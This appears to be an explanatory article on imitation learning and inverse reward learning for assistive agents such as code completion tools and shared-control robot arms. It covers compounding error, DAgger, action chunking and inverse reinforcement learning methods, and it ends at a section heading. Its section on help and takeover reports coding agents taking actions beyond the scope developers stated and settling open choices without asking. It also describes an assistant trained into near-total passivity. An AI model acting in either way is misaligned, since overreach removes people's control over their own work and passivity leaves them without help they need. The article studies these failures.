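# Imitation learning and inverse reward learning for assistive agents: limits and feedback costs

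## What is an assistive agent, and how is it taught by people?

An assistive agent is an AI system that acts alongside a person to help them reach their own goal. Examples include code completion tools, which propose the next few lines while a programmer types, and software that shares control of a robot arm with someone who has lost the use of their hands. Developers train most of these systems by one of two methods. In imitation learning, the system learns to act as skilled people do. In inverse reward learning, developers infer from people's behaviour or stated preferences what counts as a good result, then train the system to produce it. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, argue that both methods often produce agents that complete the task on their own instead of helping the person with it.

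### Two cases: code completion and a robot arm

In the code editor Cursor, a model named Tab tries to predict the programmer's next edit every time they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that completion is also the most widely used feature of Copilot, a rival product.

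*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, from operator at the lowest level through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the highest. Code completion belongs at the lowest level because the programmer stays in charge, planning the work and using the agent's support on demand. Coding agents that edit files and run commands over many turns need less from the user, so they rank higher. The paper treats the level as a design decision separate from the model's capability, so a developer can require the user's approval before each step even when the model is very strong.

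A robot arm poses a different problem, because without it the person often cannot do the task, or can do it only very slowly. An arm can move in many more ways than a two-axis joystick can control at once, so the user has to switch constantly between modes, one for sliding the hand across the table, another for raising it, and another for tilting the wrist. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* cites an expert user for whom picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes. The same paper cites a measurement that mode switching takes 17.4% of task time.

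Software can take over some of this work in turns or all at once. In the system that Kane Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, tested, the user steers the arm near an object and then taps a circle on a touchscreen, which starts an automatic grasp. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, mix the two sources of control many times a second instead. Each action in their system is a list of seven numbers, six for the motion of the robot's hand and one for the gripper. For the six motion numbers the arm carries out

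α × (the software's command) + (1 − α) × (the person's command),

where α lies between 0 and 1. When the person leaves the controls alone, α is 1 and the software drives. When the person moves the stick, α drops: to 0 in one version, to one half in another, and in a third to a value that depends on how closely the two commands point the same way.

The benefit of an assistive agent can be large. Engineers at UCLA built a robotic arm that a person steers with brain signals picked up by a cap, while an AI system uses a camera to infer which block the person means to move. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that one participant, paralysed from the waist down, moved four blocks into place in about six and a half minutes with the AI's help but could not finish the task without it.

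### Help, takeover and passivity

An agent helps when it brings the person closer to their goal or saves them effort, while leaving them the parts of the task they want for themselves. Takeover is a failure in which the agent does work or makes a choice that the person wanted to keep. Writing on AI safety often uses the word for AI systems seizing power, but here it has only the narrower meaning. Passivity is the opposite failure, in which the agent does too little to be useful.

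Ellis and colleagues describe what takeover is like for a programmer. The assistant suggests a large block of code, and the programmer accepts it but then has to spend time repairing the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. They propose an agent that completes the routine parts and stops to "cede control" when an important decision comes up.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, sorted the complaints in 20,574 real coding sessions, and two of their categories bear on takeover. "Self-initiated overreach" covers actions beyond the scope the developer stated, which is the plainest form of takeover. "Misread developer intent" covers plausible but wrong readings of a request, as when a developer asked for pagination, meaning pages to click through, and the agent built an endless scroll. This also bears on takeover because the request left a choice open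 and the agent made that choice without asking, though it looks more like an honest mistake.

People differ in which parts of a task they want to keep doing themselves, and performance figures do not reveal this. Kane Styler and colleagues had twelve power-wheelchair users fetch a drink and make popcorn with a robot arm, both with automatic grasping and by joystick alone. The automation reduced participants' reported workload, shortened the tasks and raised the success rate. Six participants preferred the automation, five preferred the joystick and one had no preference. Those who chose the joystick cited control and flexibility, and several were trying to beat the machine. Zhou and colleagues similarly tested their system with a man with quadriplegia who had long experience of driving robot arms. The system matched or improved on his success rate and shortened his task times, but he still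 ranked driving the arm himself first.

These studies are small, and Kane Styler and colleagues always ran the automated mode first, so participants had already practiced when they began the joystick trials. The studies can't show how common such preferences are, but they do show that one user can find an automatic grasp helpful while another feels the same grasp takes away control.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of passivity in *AssistanceZero*. They trained assistants to help build houses in a version of Minecraft without telling them what the house should look like. Their first attempt used PPO, a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a score. The trained assistant built 0.0% of the house, and its simulated partner used 203 building actions, compared with 200 when working alone. Early in training, most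 of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to place hardly any.

Jackson and colleagues point out, though, that even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning sometimes could not predict what the programmer will do next, and that it should suggest nothing in those cases.

### States, actions and a goal only one side knows

The theory behind both training methods divides a task into steps. A state is the situation at one step, and an action is what someone does in it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of a language model completing a sentence. The first state is "The color of the sky", and the first action is adding the word "is". The new state is "The color of the sky is", and the second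 action is adding "blue". The model is the policy, and the horizon, or number of steps, is two. For Zhou and colleagues' robot arm, the state consists of camera images and the arm's position, and the action is the list of seven numbers.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions an expert took in them. A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions by how good they are for the person. This rule is simple to write for the Minecraft task, where a correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. Nobody can write such a rule for most language tasks, and Sun and van der Schaar treat its absence as the central difficulty because developers then have to construct a reward function from data about people.

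The textbook version of this picture has a single actor. An assistive agent shares its task with a second one, who knows something it does not. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote this down as a game between a person and a robot. At each step both see the state *s*. The person takes an action *h*, the robot takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state. Both receive the same reward,

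R(*s*, *h*, *a*; θ),

where θ (theta) stands for the person's goal. The person knows θ from the start and the robot does not. The person's policy can therefore depend on the state and on θ, while the robot's can depend only on the state and on what has happened so far. The two do well together to the extent that their rewards, summed over the whole horizon, come out high on average across the goals the person might have.

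A robot that shares a person's reward should help that person get what they want, without wanting it for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone go for coffee every morning. The robot should learn to get coffee for that person, rather than to want coffee itself.

Code completion fits this description closely. Ellis and colleagues treat the program text as the state and a suggested continuation as the agent's action. The person accepts or rejects the suggestion and keeps typing, or declares the program finished. θ is what the program is meant to do, which the programmer knows but the agent can only infer from the text. Researchers call training an agent specifically to do well in this setting "solving an assistance game", but the setting is common to all helpers, however their developers trained them.

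### Copying the expert, or inferring a reward

Imitation learning needs little besides demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy to make the expert's action in each recorded state more probable. Developers of language models call the same procedure supervised fine-tuning. Nobody has to define what makes an action good, which helps when that is hard to do. Good driving, for example, is hard to express as a score, and Sun and van der Schaar mention ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988 that learned to mimic human drivers. Some demonstrations are expensive, such as an hour of an expert guiding a robot arm. Others already exist. A finished program records what its author wrote at every point in the file, and GitHub used nearly ten million code repositories to prepare its completion model before fine-tuning.

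In inverse reward learning, the developer first infers a reward function from evidence about people, then trains a policy to maximise it, usually by reinforcement learning. The evidence can again be demonstrations. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it infers the reward someone was pursuing from a record of their behaviour. With language models, the evidence is more often comparisons. People say which of two outputs they prefer, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their answers, and the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model predicts people will prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

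People also give evidence during ordinary use, for example by correcting the agent. In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues' final assistant built some walls too tall. When the player broke a single block, the assistant removed the rest of the excess. *SWE-chat (2026)*, a collection of real coding sessions, separates corrections, where the user redirects the agent or supplies missing information, from rejections, where the user refuses or undoes its work, and from reports that something is broken.

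Accepting or rejecting a suggestion takes less effort than any other feedback, because it is one keypress that the programmer was going to make anyway. Cursor trains its model directly on these responses, without a separate reward model. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues describe, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which is *p* − 0.25. The model therefore scores best by making a suggestion only when it estimates the chance of acceptance to be above 25%. A developer could make the assistant suggest less often by changing the scores to raise that threshold.

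A developer's choice of reward also shapes the agent in less obvious ways. GitHub found that focusing heavily on acceptance rate can favour many short, simple suggestions. An early version trained by reinforcement learning instead produced overlong completions full of comments. GitHub now also measures how many of the accepted characters remain in the code, because programmers accept a lot of code that they later delete.

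### A wall of ten blocks

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a building task small enough to work through by hand. A person has one of two block shapes in mind and takes turns placing blocks with a robot. The robot learns nothing from the person's first block, because both shapes begin with it. If the robot interprets each move as if the person were building alone, and was confident enough in the wrong shape at the start, it can then complete that shape whatever the person does.

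A slightly longer task has the same structure and simpler arithmetic. A person is building a wall of ten blocks to one of two designs, A or B. The first six blocks are the same in both designs and the last four are different. The person knows which design they want. The agent knows both designs, and knows the person wants A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. At any point it can place the next block or wait.

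If the agent places a right block, it saves the person the one action of placing it themselves. If it places a wrong one, it adds one action, because the person has to remove it before placing the right block, which they would have had to place anyway. Waiting doesn't change the number of actions the person has to take.

In the terms above, the state is the wall so far, θ is either A or B, and the reward for each block the agent places is +1 if it spares the person an action and −1 if it adds one. A demonstration would be the record of an earlier builder placing all ten blocks alone. This reward counts only labour. It leaves out whether the person minds the agent choosing between A and B before they have shown which one they want, and some people would mind even if the agent guessed right.

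## How well can an agent learn by copying experts?

Behaviour cloning turns records like that earlier builder's into a policy. The developer splits each demonstration into pairs of a state *s* and the expert's action *a*, and looks for the policy π with the smallest value of

L(π) = −Σ log π(*a* | *s*),

where the sum runs over every pair in the data. This is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, or log loss for short. A pair adds 0.11 to the sum if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01, so being confidently wrong costs the most.

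Training starts with a neural network that assigns roughly arbitrary probabilities to actions. The training program takes a batch of states, computes the probability the network gives each recorded action, adds up the losses and shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total. It repeats this until the loss stops falling on demonstrations held out from training. On the ten-block wall, the loss falls almost to zero for the six blocks that the two designs share. At the seventh, if 60% of past builders wanted design A, the loss is lowest when the policy gives A's block a probability of 0.6, because the policy's input includes only the wall, not the design each builder had in mind.

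The policy never acts during training, so it learns only from states that experts reached. But in use, it has to work in states that its own actions helped produce.

### Compounding error

A cloned driving policy might drift slightly towards the edge of the road. Good drivers rarely go there, so the demonstrations contain few examples of how to steer back. The policy is therefore likely to make another mistake and drift further, a problem known as compounding error.

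Let ε be the policy's chance of a wrong action in the states the expert visits, and H the horizon. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give a short argument that bounds the harm from these mistakes. It assumes that one mistake leaves the agent lost for the rest of the task. A mistake at the first step then means H lost steps, a mistake at the second means H − 1, and so on. Weighted by their probabilities, these add up to at most εH² expected lost steps. For an error rate of 0.001 and a horizon of 100, the bound is 10 lost steps, though the sum itself is about 4.9. Doubling the horizon raises the bound to 40.

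Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound holds for any task where each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and that in some tasks the cost does grow with the square of the horizon. Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects examples in the states the learner reaches. The expert first gives ordinary demonstrations, and the developer trains a policy on them. The policy then runs, and the expert labels each state it reached with the action they would have taken there. The developer adds these labels to the data, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats the cycle. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation. Policies trained this way steered a kart in a racing game and played Super Mario Bros. better than policies from earlier methods.

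The corresponding bound is linear in the horizon H. If a policy has error rate ε in the states it reaches itself, its cost exceeds the expert's by at most uHε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the task if the expert takes over immediately. If a mistake adds only one step, u is 1, and the bound for the example above is 0.1 instead of 10.

That comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. It uses the same ε on both sides, but DAgger's ε is the error rate in the learner's own states, where the right action may be harder to predict. The theorem for the full algorithm also adds a constant to the bound. The bound depends on u as well. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, u is as large as H and the bound goes back to 10.

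An assistant working with a person is often in the favourable case. A programmer can reject a wrong line with one keypress, which keeps u small, although the person then does the recovering. The programmer also supplies some of DAgger's labels as a by-product, because whatever they type after accepting a suggestion is an expert's action in a state the agent helped to produce.

### Does a longer task have to be harder?

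Two later results seem to contradict each other. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, while Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the loss from cloning need not depend on the horizon.

Rajaraman and colleagues study tabular problems, in which the agent can list every state and learns what to do in each one separately at each step. With |S| states and *n* demonstrations from an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, cloning does worse than the expert by at most about |S|H²/*n*. No algorithm improves on this by more than a constant factor across all such problems, because some rare states never appear in the data. In those states the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action leads, and the proof uses a problem in which a wrong guess there is ruinous. In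 the worst case, querying the expert during the *n* runs does not help, so DAgger cannot beat cloning. This is consistent with the linear bound above, because recovery is impossible in these problems and u is about H.

Knowing how actions change the state helps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives an algorithm that uses this knowledge to reduce error growth from H² to H^1.5, and *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) proves that no algorithm can achieve a lower exponent in general.

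Foster and colleagues start from different assumptions. The expert is again deterministic, meaning that the same state always brings the same action. The expert's policy is one of a finite set Π of candidates that the learner chooses from. The reward for a whole run lies between 0 and R. Cloning with log loss then falls short of the expert by at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of candidates. H does not appear.

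A simplified case shows why. Suppose each candidate always picks the same action in a given state, and the developer keeps one that matched all of 1,000 demonstrations from start to finish. A candidate that would depart from the expert in at least 2% of runs has at most a 0.98^1000 chance of passing, or about one in 600 million. Even with a million candidates, the chance that any such candidate passes is below 0.2%. So the candidate the developer keeps almost certainly departs from the expert in fewer than 2% of runs, regardless of run length. A run with a departure loses at most R, so the average loss per run is less than 0.02R.

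The older argument is based on an error rate per step and requires the assumption that errors are spread across as many runs as possible. With an error rate of 0.001 per step and 100 steps per run, errors spread this way spoil about one run in ten, while the same number concentrated in as few runs as possible would spoil one in a thousand. Foster and colleagues avoid the assumption by counting spoiled runs directly.

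The horizon H can still affect the result through R and Π. If the agent can earn a reward of up to 1 at each step, R equals H. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, log |Π| grows in proportion to H. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the agent's shortfall relative to the expert then grows as follows.

| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
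| Reward for the whole run capped | no growth | H |
| Reward of up to 1 at every step | H | H² |

Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case is the bottom right cell. Nearly all neural policies, including the transformers behind code completion, use the same parameters at every step, so they belong in the left column. According to Foster and colleagues, even a learner that can query the expert cannot in general improve on cloning in that column. Querying may still help in cases the theorem doesn't cover, such as when no candidate policy exactly matches the expert. When they lengthened two tasks, a simulated walking robot and an Atari shooting game, the gap between clone and expert did not grow, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. Results on text generation mostly agreed but were less clear-cut.

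But human experts fit these assumptions badly, because their choices will look partly random to almost any model. When the expert is partly random, the error shrinks only with the square root of *n*. If every step can also earn reward, the number of demonstrations needed for a useful policy grows as H², even with shared parameters. The horizon-free result is therefore probably best read as showing that cloning can work on long tasks, not that an assistant trained on real people will avoid the problem.

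### Why continuous actions are worse

The argument about spoiled runs assumes that the clone can match the expert exactly. It can when the action is the next word of a program, but a robot arm's command is a list of real numbers, and a learned policy will practically never reproduce every digit. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a learner that, after *n* examples, gets within 1/*n* of the right number on average but misses the exact value 100% of the time. Every run then departs from the expert at the first step, so the clone's performance depends on whether small departures die out or grow.

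A copying agent's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that look safe. Simchowitz and colleagues study a smooth, deterministic expert controlling a stable machine, where "stable" means that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially with time, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. They also require the learned policy to be simple, which means that its action varies smoothly with the current state, apart from random noise that is the same in every state. Suppose a learner can reach an error of ε on the expert's own states. For some problems of this kind, any method that returns a simple policy will still have an error of at least a constant times 1.05^H · ε, up to a ceiling, when the policy runs for H steps. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

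The proof relies on two machines that no learner can distinguish using the demonstrations. In the paper's one-dimensional version of the problem, an error of size *x* becomes either 1.1*x* or −1.1*x* at the next step, depending on the machine, and the policy can add a correction. A correction of −1.1*x* removes the error on one machine but turns it into −2.2*x* on the other, and no fixed multiple of *x* works for both. In the full theorem, unlike in this example, both machines would settle down by themselves if the policy did nothing. But doing nothing doesn't match the demonstrations, and any smooth policy that does match them makes at least one of the machines unstable. In simulations of such a system, random commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies. The cloned policy's errors in use also rose during training while its loss on held-out demonstrations fell,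 so a developer watching the loss would not have noticed the problem.

Inferring a reward from the same demonstrations does not avoid this result unless the learner can also practise on the machine. If the machine is unstable without control and its state has enough dimensions, the factor rises to 2^H and applies to every method and every kind of policy.

These results describe the worst problems in a class. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, but the cloned policies did not get worse as the horizon grew. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids the blow-up when the expert's states are spread widely enough, because the data then show how the expert responds to small disturbances in every direction.

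### Chunks of actions and noisy demonstrations

Robotics developers were already using two methods that turn out to help. In one, action chunking, the policy observes once, predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, show that on a stable machine this keeps the error in use to a constant times the training error, however long the task. The policy does not react to its own errors during a chunk, so it cannot amplify them, and the machine's stability shrinks them. Fairly short chunks are enough. Predicting a long sequence but carrying out only its first action does not help.

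Chunking depends on the machine being stable. In the same study, chunking was disastrous on a simulated running robot that lacked this stability. Many robot arms are effectively stable because a fast low-level controller moves the joints to put the hand where the policy specifies, and small errors die out at that level.

For unstable machines, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. They add small random disturbances to the expert's commands but record the commands the expert intended, so the data include the expert's recoveries. When a policy is trained on an even mix of disturbed and undisturbed runs, its error grows only linearly with the horizon. On simulated robots, this did about as well as DAgger with a single round of data collection. Recording the disturbed commands rather than the intended ones ruined the policy's performance.

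Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, doubt that compounding error is the main reason chunking works in practice. Human demonstrators rely on memory, so they pause or commit to a plan for reasons the current camera image does not show. Most robot policies receive only the last one or two frames, but a long chunk lets them carry a plan through. To test this explanation, Zeng and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks with two kinds of demonstrator, one that used memory and one that acted only on the current view. With the memoryless demonstrator, success fell almost steadily as the policy took more actions between observations, and observing before every action worked best. On a furniture assembly task, trying to reduce compounding error directly with a variant of DAgger changed the effect of chunking much less than using the memoryless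 demonstrator did. When policies had a long enough history of frames, chunking stopped helping, and the policies that observed most often did best.

Zhang and colleagues found that chunking helped on one task even with a memoryless expert. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small training set may have inflated compounding error on that task. Another possibility they raise is that the expert, which succeeded only about 70% of the time, was not really memoryless once its failures were filtered out. Zeng and colleagues trained their own policies on at least 200 demonstrations. Both accounts could be right, and chunking may matter most as a remedy for compounding error when demonstrations are scarce.

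The disagreement matters for assistive arms because leading systems carry out chunks of actions lasting half a second to a second without using new observations, so the arm may miss the person changing their mind. If a longer history works as well as Zeng and colleagues found, a developer can avoid this problem.

### Rounding actions into tokens

Developers can also make continuous actions discrete. Many robot policies are now transformers that output tokens, as language models do, so developers round each command to one of a fixed set of values. The clone can then match the rounded action exactly, but no amount of data removes the rounding error.

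Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, work out how that rounding error spreads. They assume that the machine is stable under the expert and that small changes of state only slightly change the policy's probabilities for each token. For an expert whose choices are partly random, the shortfall is then at most of the order of

H · √(log |Π| / *n*) + H² · q,

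where q is the average rounding error per step. The growth is polynomial and not exponential. Still, with q at 0.001 and a horizon of 100 the second term is 10 before constants, the same as in the classic bound for cloning.

The rounding method also matters. Dividing each number's range into narrow bins keeps the rounding error small everywhere. Some developers instead train a network to choose the set of values. Cao and Xie construct a case where such a scheme has a tiny average error on the expert's data but loses a fixed amount of reward at every step when the agent acts, because the network placed a boundary where small changes of state flip the rounded action.

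Cao and Xie also give a method that reduces the rounding term to H · q, or 0.1 in the example. The developer trains a simulator on the same demonstrations, lets the policy act inside it from the real starting state, and replays the resulting actions on the real machine. The proof requires an accurate simulator, which is hard to learn over many steps. The method also suits an assistant poorly, because the agent would observe the person and the world only at the start of the task. Cao and Xie suggest applying it in short stretches, which is again a form of chunking.

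### Learning when to stop

All these guarantees assume that the agent works in the same environment as the expert did. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) drops that assumption but allows the agent to stop. For example, suppose a car that learned to drive on dry, sunny roads meets a blizzard. If it simply copies the expert, it attempts its usual turn, but if it is allowed to stop, it pulls over.

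The learner gets full demonstrations from the old environment, but from the new one it gets only the states an expert passed through, without the actions. The algorithm collects every candidate policy that agrees with all the demonstrations and chooses one to act. It then uses the states from the new environment to select a small group of the others as validators, looking for policies that would disagree with the chosen one early enough to stop it. The chosen policy acts as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement.

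Goel and colleagues want the agent to stop rarely in the old environment and, in the new one, to do about as well as the expert until it stops. With *n* runs from each environment and a deterministic expert, both the stopping rate and the shortfall (as a share of the largest possible cost) are at most on the order of √(log |Π| / *n*). Getting both below 1% therefore takes on the order of 10,000 · log |Π| runs from each environment. More runs are needed if the expert acts partly at random.

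Stopping suits an assistive agent better than an autonomous one because someone is there to take over. It resembles Ellis and colleagues' proposal that an assistant should hand back control at important decisions. Goel and colleagues' agent, however, stops when the demonstrations don't determine the expert's next action, even if the choice is trivial and the person would happily leave it to the agent. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the stop. Stopping is harmless for a program that suggests code, but a robot arm that stops with a full cup halfway to someone's mouth creates a new problem for that person.

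### What more demonstrations cannot fix

Every bound above measures how far the agent falls short of the expert. With unlimited data and a suitable set of candidates, that shortfall goes to zero. Foster and colleagues don't assume that the expert is any good, so their theorem also holds for a bad one. If every programmer in the data leaves files open, a perfect clone will too. A clone can sometimes do better than its demonstrators, for instance by always taking their most common action and so avoiding their occasional mistakes. But developers can't count on this, because the loss rewards only agreement with the expert.

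More data of the same kind also doesn't show the learner what to do in situations the demonstrators never met. Goel and colleagues point out that if a new environment shares no states with the old one, even infinitely many demonstrations cannot determine what the expert would do there. The learner can stop, or it can guess from whatever similarity its network finds. Sun and van der Schaar describe the same limit for learning from any fixed set of records, including methods that infer a reward, because the learner cannot try out behaviour missing from the data.

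Some of the situations missing from expert data are ordinary ones for a helper. Builders who work alone and know what they want do not remove correct blocks, so recordings of them, however many, contain no example of what to do when a person removes a block that the agent has just placed.

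## How does an agent infer a reward from what people do?

If an agent knows what a builder is trying to make, it can work out how to respond when the builder removes a block, even if no recording shows this. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the agent tries to infer the goal by searching for a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour.

### Rewards that make the expert optimal

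Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In their simplest case the expert always acts optimally, and the developer knows the expert's whole policy and where every action leads. The reward function is a list *R* with one number per state. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action,

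(T − T′)(I − γT)^−1 *R* ≥ 0

in every state. T is a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's action, T′ is the same table for the alternative, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying *R* by (I − γT)^−1 gives the value of each state, meaning the discounted total reward the expert will collect from there on. The factor T − T′ compares the states that the two actions lead to. In short, the alternative must never have better prospects than the expert's choice.

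Many reward functions pass this test. If a builder always places design B's block at the seventh step, scores of 1 for that block and 0 for A's would explain the choice, but so would 100 and 99. A reward of zero everywhere also passes, because it makes every policy equally good. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes how Ng and Russell choose the reward that makes the expert's action beat the next best one by as much as possible. They cap the size of the rewards and add a penalty that pushes the reward of most states to zero. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can find this reward. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* applies the same technique to human feedback as well.

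This version assumes that people always choose optimally, so it handles their mistakes badly. Suppose a builder who wants design B places design A's block in one session out of ten. Both choices can be optimal only if the reward values the two blocks equally, so the agent learns nothing about which design the builder prefers.

### Matching the expert's feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can do as well as the expert without finding the expert's true reward. They assume that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of known features. For driving, these might include whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. The developer doesn't know the weights *w*. The total reward for a drive is then

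*w* · μ,

where μ lists the discounted total of each feature over the drive, known as the feature counts. If the agent's average counts equal the expert's, the two earn the same reward on average, whatever the weights are. If the counts are a distance ε apart, the rewards differ by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and measures its feature counts. It then finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. Reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights, and the algorithm adds that policy to its collection and repeats the search. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε. The developer can then pick a policy from the collection by hand, or have the agent choose one at random before each run, with probabilities that bring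 its average counts close to the expert's.

The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not states. With ten features, about 12,000 demonstrations are enough for a 95% probability that the shortfall stays below 10% of the largest possible total. This is a worst-case guarantee, so practical problems may need far fewer.

Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise such a reward, not that they succeed. But an agent that matches a careless driver's feature counts will crash as often as that driver does. The guarantee also depends on the list of features. If the list omits something the expert cares about, the agent can do worse than the expert by an amount that grows with the importance of the omission.

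### Maximum entropy

Many different mixtures of policies can produce the same feature counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them by spreading probability over whole paths as evenly as the counts allow, which is what maximising entropy means. When each action has a certain outcome, the result is

P(path) = exp(*w* · *f*) / Z,

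where *f* is the path's feature counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The model therefore expects people to take worse paths sometimes, but bad ones rarely.

To find the weights, the developer makes the recorded paths as probable as possible. The direction in which to move the weights turns out to be simple:

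(the expert's average feature counts) − (the counts the model expects).

If drivers average eight miles of motorway per trip and the current weights predict six, the algorithm raises the weight on motorway miles. It computes each prediction in two passes over the road map. A backward pass from the destination sums exp(reward) over all the routes from each point, which gives the probability of each turn. A forward pass from the start uses those probabilities to compute how often a driver would use each road. The algorithm repeats both passes after each weight change until the predicted averages match the observed ones.

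Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 22 features for things such as road type, speed and turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted routes for the other 7,403, given the start and destination. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for always choosing the fastest route and 75.3% for a maximum-margin method.

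Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the original formula is biased towards risk-seeking when actions have uncertain outcomes, because it mixes the randomness of the world with the randomness of the person's choices. Later versions count only the randomness of the person's choices.

### A probability for every reward

All the methods so far return one set of weights or one policy. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposed keeping every candidate reward and giving each one a probability. The agent starts with a prior, its belief before it sees the person act. After each action, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a person with that reward would have acted this way, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

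This calculation needs a human model, which is an assumption about how goals produce actions. The usual choice is a person who is noisily rational:

P(*a* | *s*, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(*s*, *a*; θ)).

Here θ is the person's goal and Q is the value of the action, the total reward the person would get by taking it now and acting optimally afterwards. The number β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. Researchers also call this model Boltzmann-rational.

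In the ten-block wall, the agent starts with a probability of 0.6 for design A and 0.4 for B. Suppose that a block has value 1 to the person if it fits their design and 0 if it doesn't, and that β is 2. At the seventh step, the person picks the right block with probability

e² / (e² + 1) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88,

and the wrong one with probability 0.12. The first six blocks are the same in both designs, so they leave the agent's belief where it was. If the seventh block fits B, then

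P(B) = (0.4 × 0.88) / (0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.12) = 0.83.

An eighth block that fits B raises P(B) to 0.97. The size of these updates depends heavily on β. The seventh block would have raised P(B) from 0.40 to only 0.52 at β = 0.5, but to 0.99 at β = 5, so an agent that overestimates how careful people are will become confident too quickly.

Most tasks have far too many possible rewards to enumerate, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through them. At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward, works out the best policy for the new one, and accepts or rejects the change so that, over time, it visits each reward roughly in proportion to its probability. Averaging the visited rewards gives the agent a single reward to maximise. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for this average has the smallest expected loss.

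The model assumes that the person is pursuing the reward rather than experimenting, and that they act the same way over time. Ramachandran and Amir simulated two kinds of imperfect demonstrator, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method recovered the reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's in both cases. This is mildly reassuring because a short-sighted planner's mistakes are not random.

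In the Bayesian view, Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the most probable reward if the agent knows an optimal expert's full policy and has a prior that favours rewards near zero. Choi and Kim (2011) show in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier IRL algorithms fit the same framework.

### Whole plans, single steps and hidden reasons

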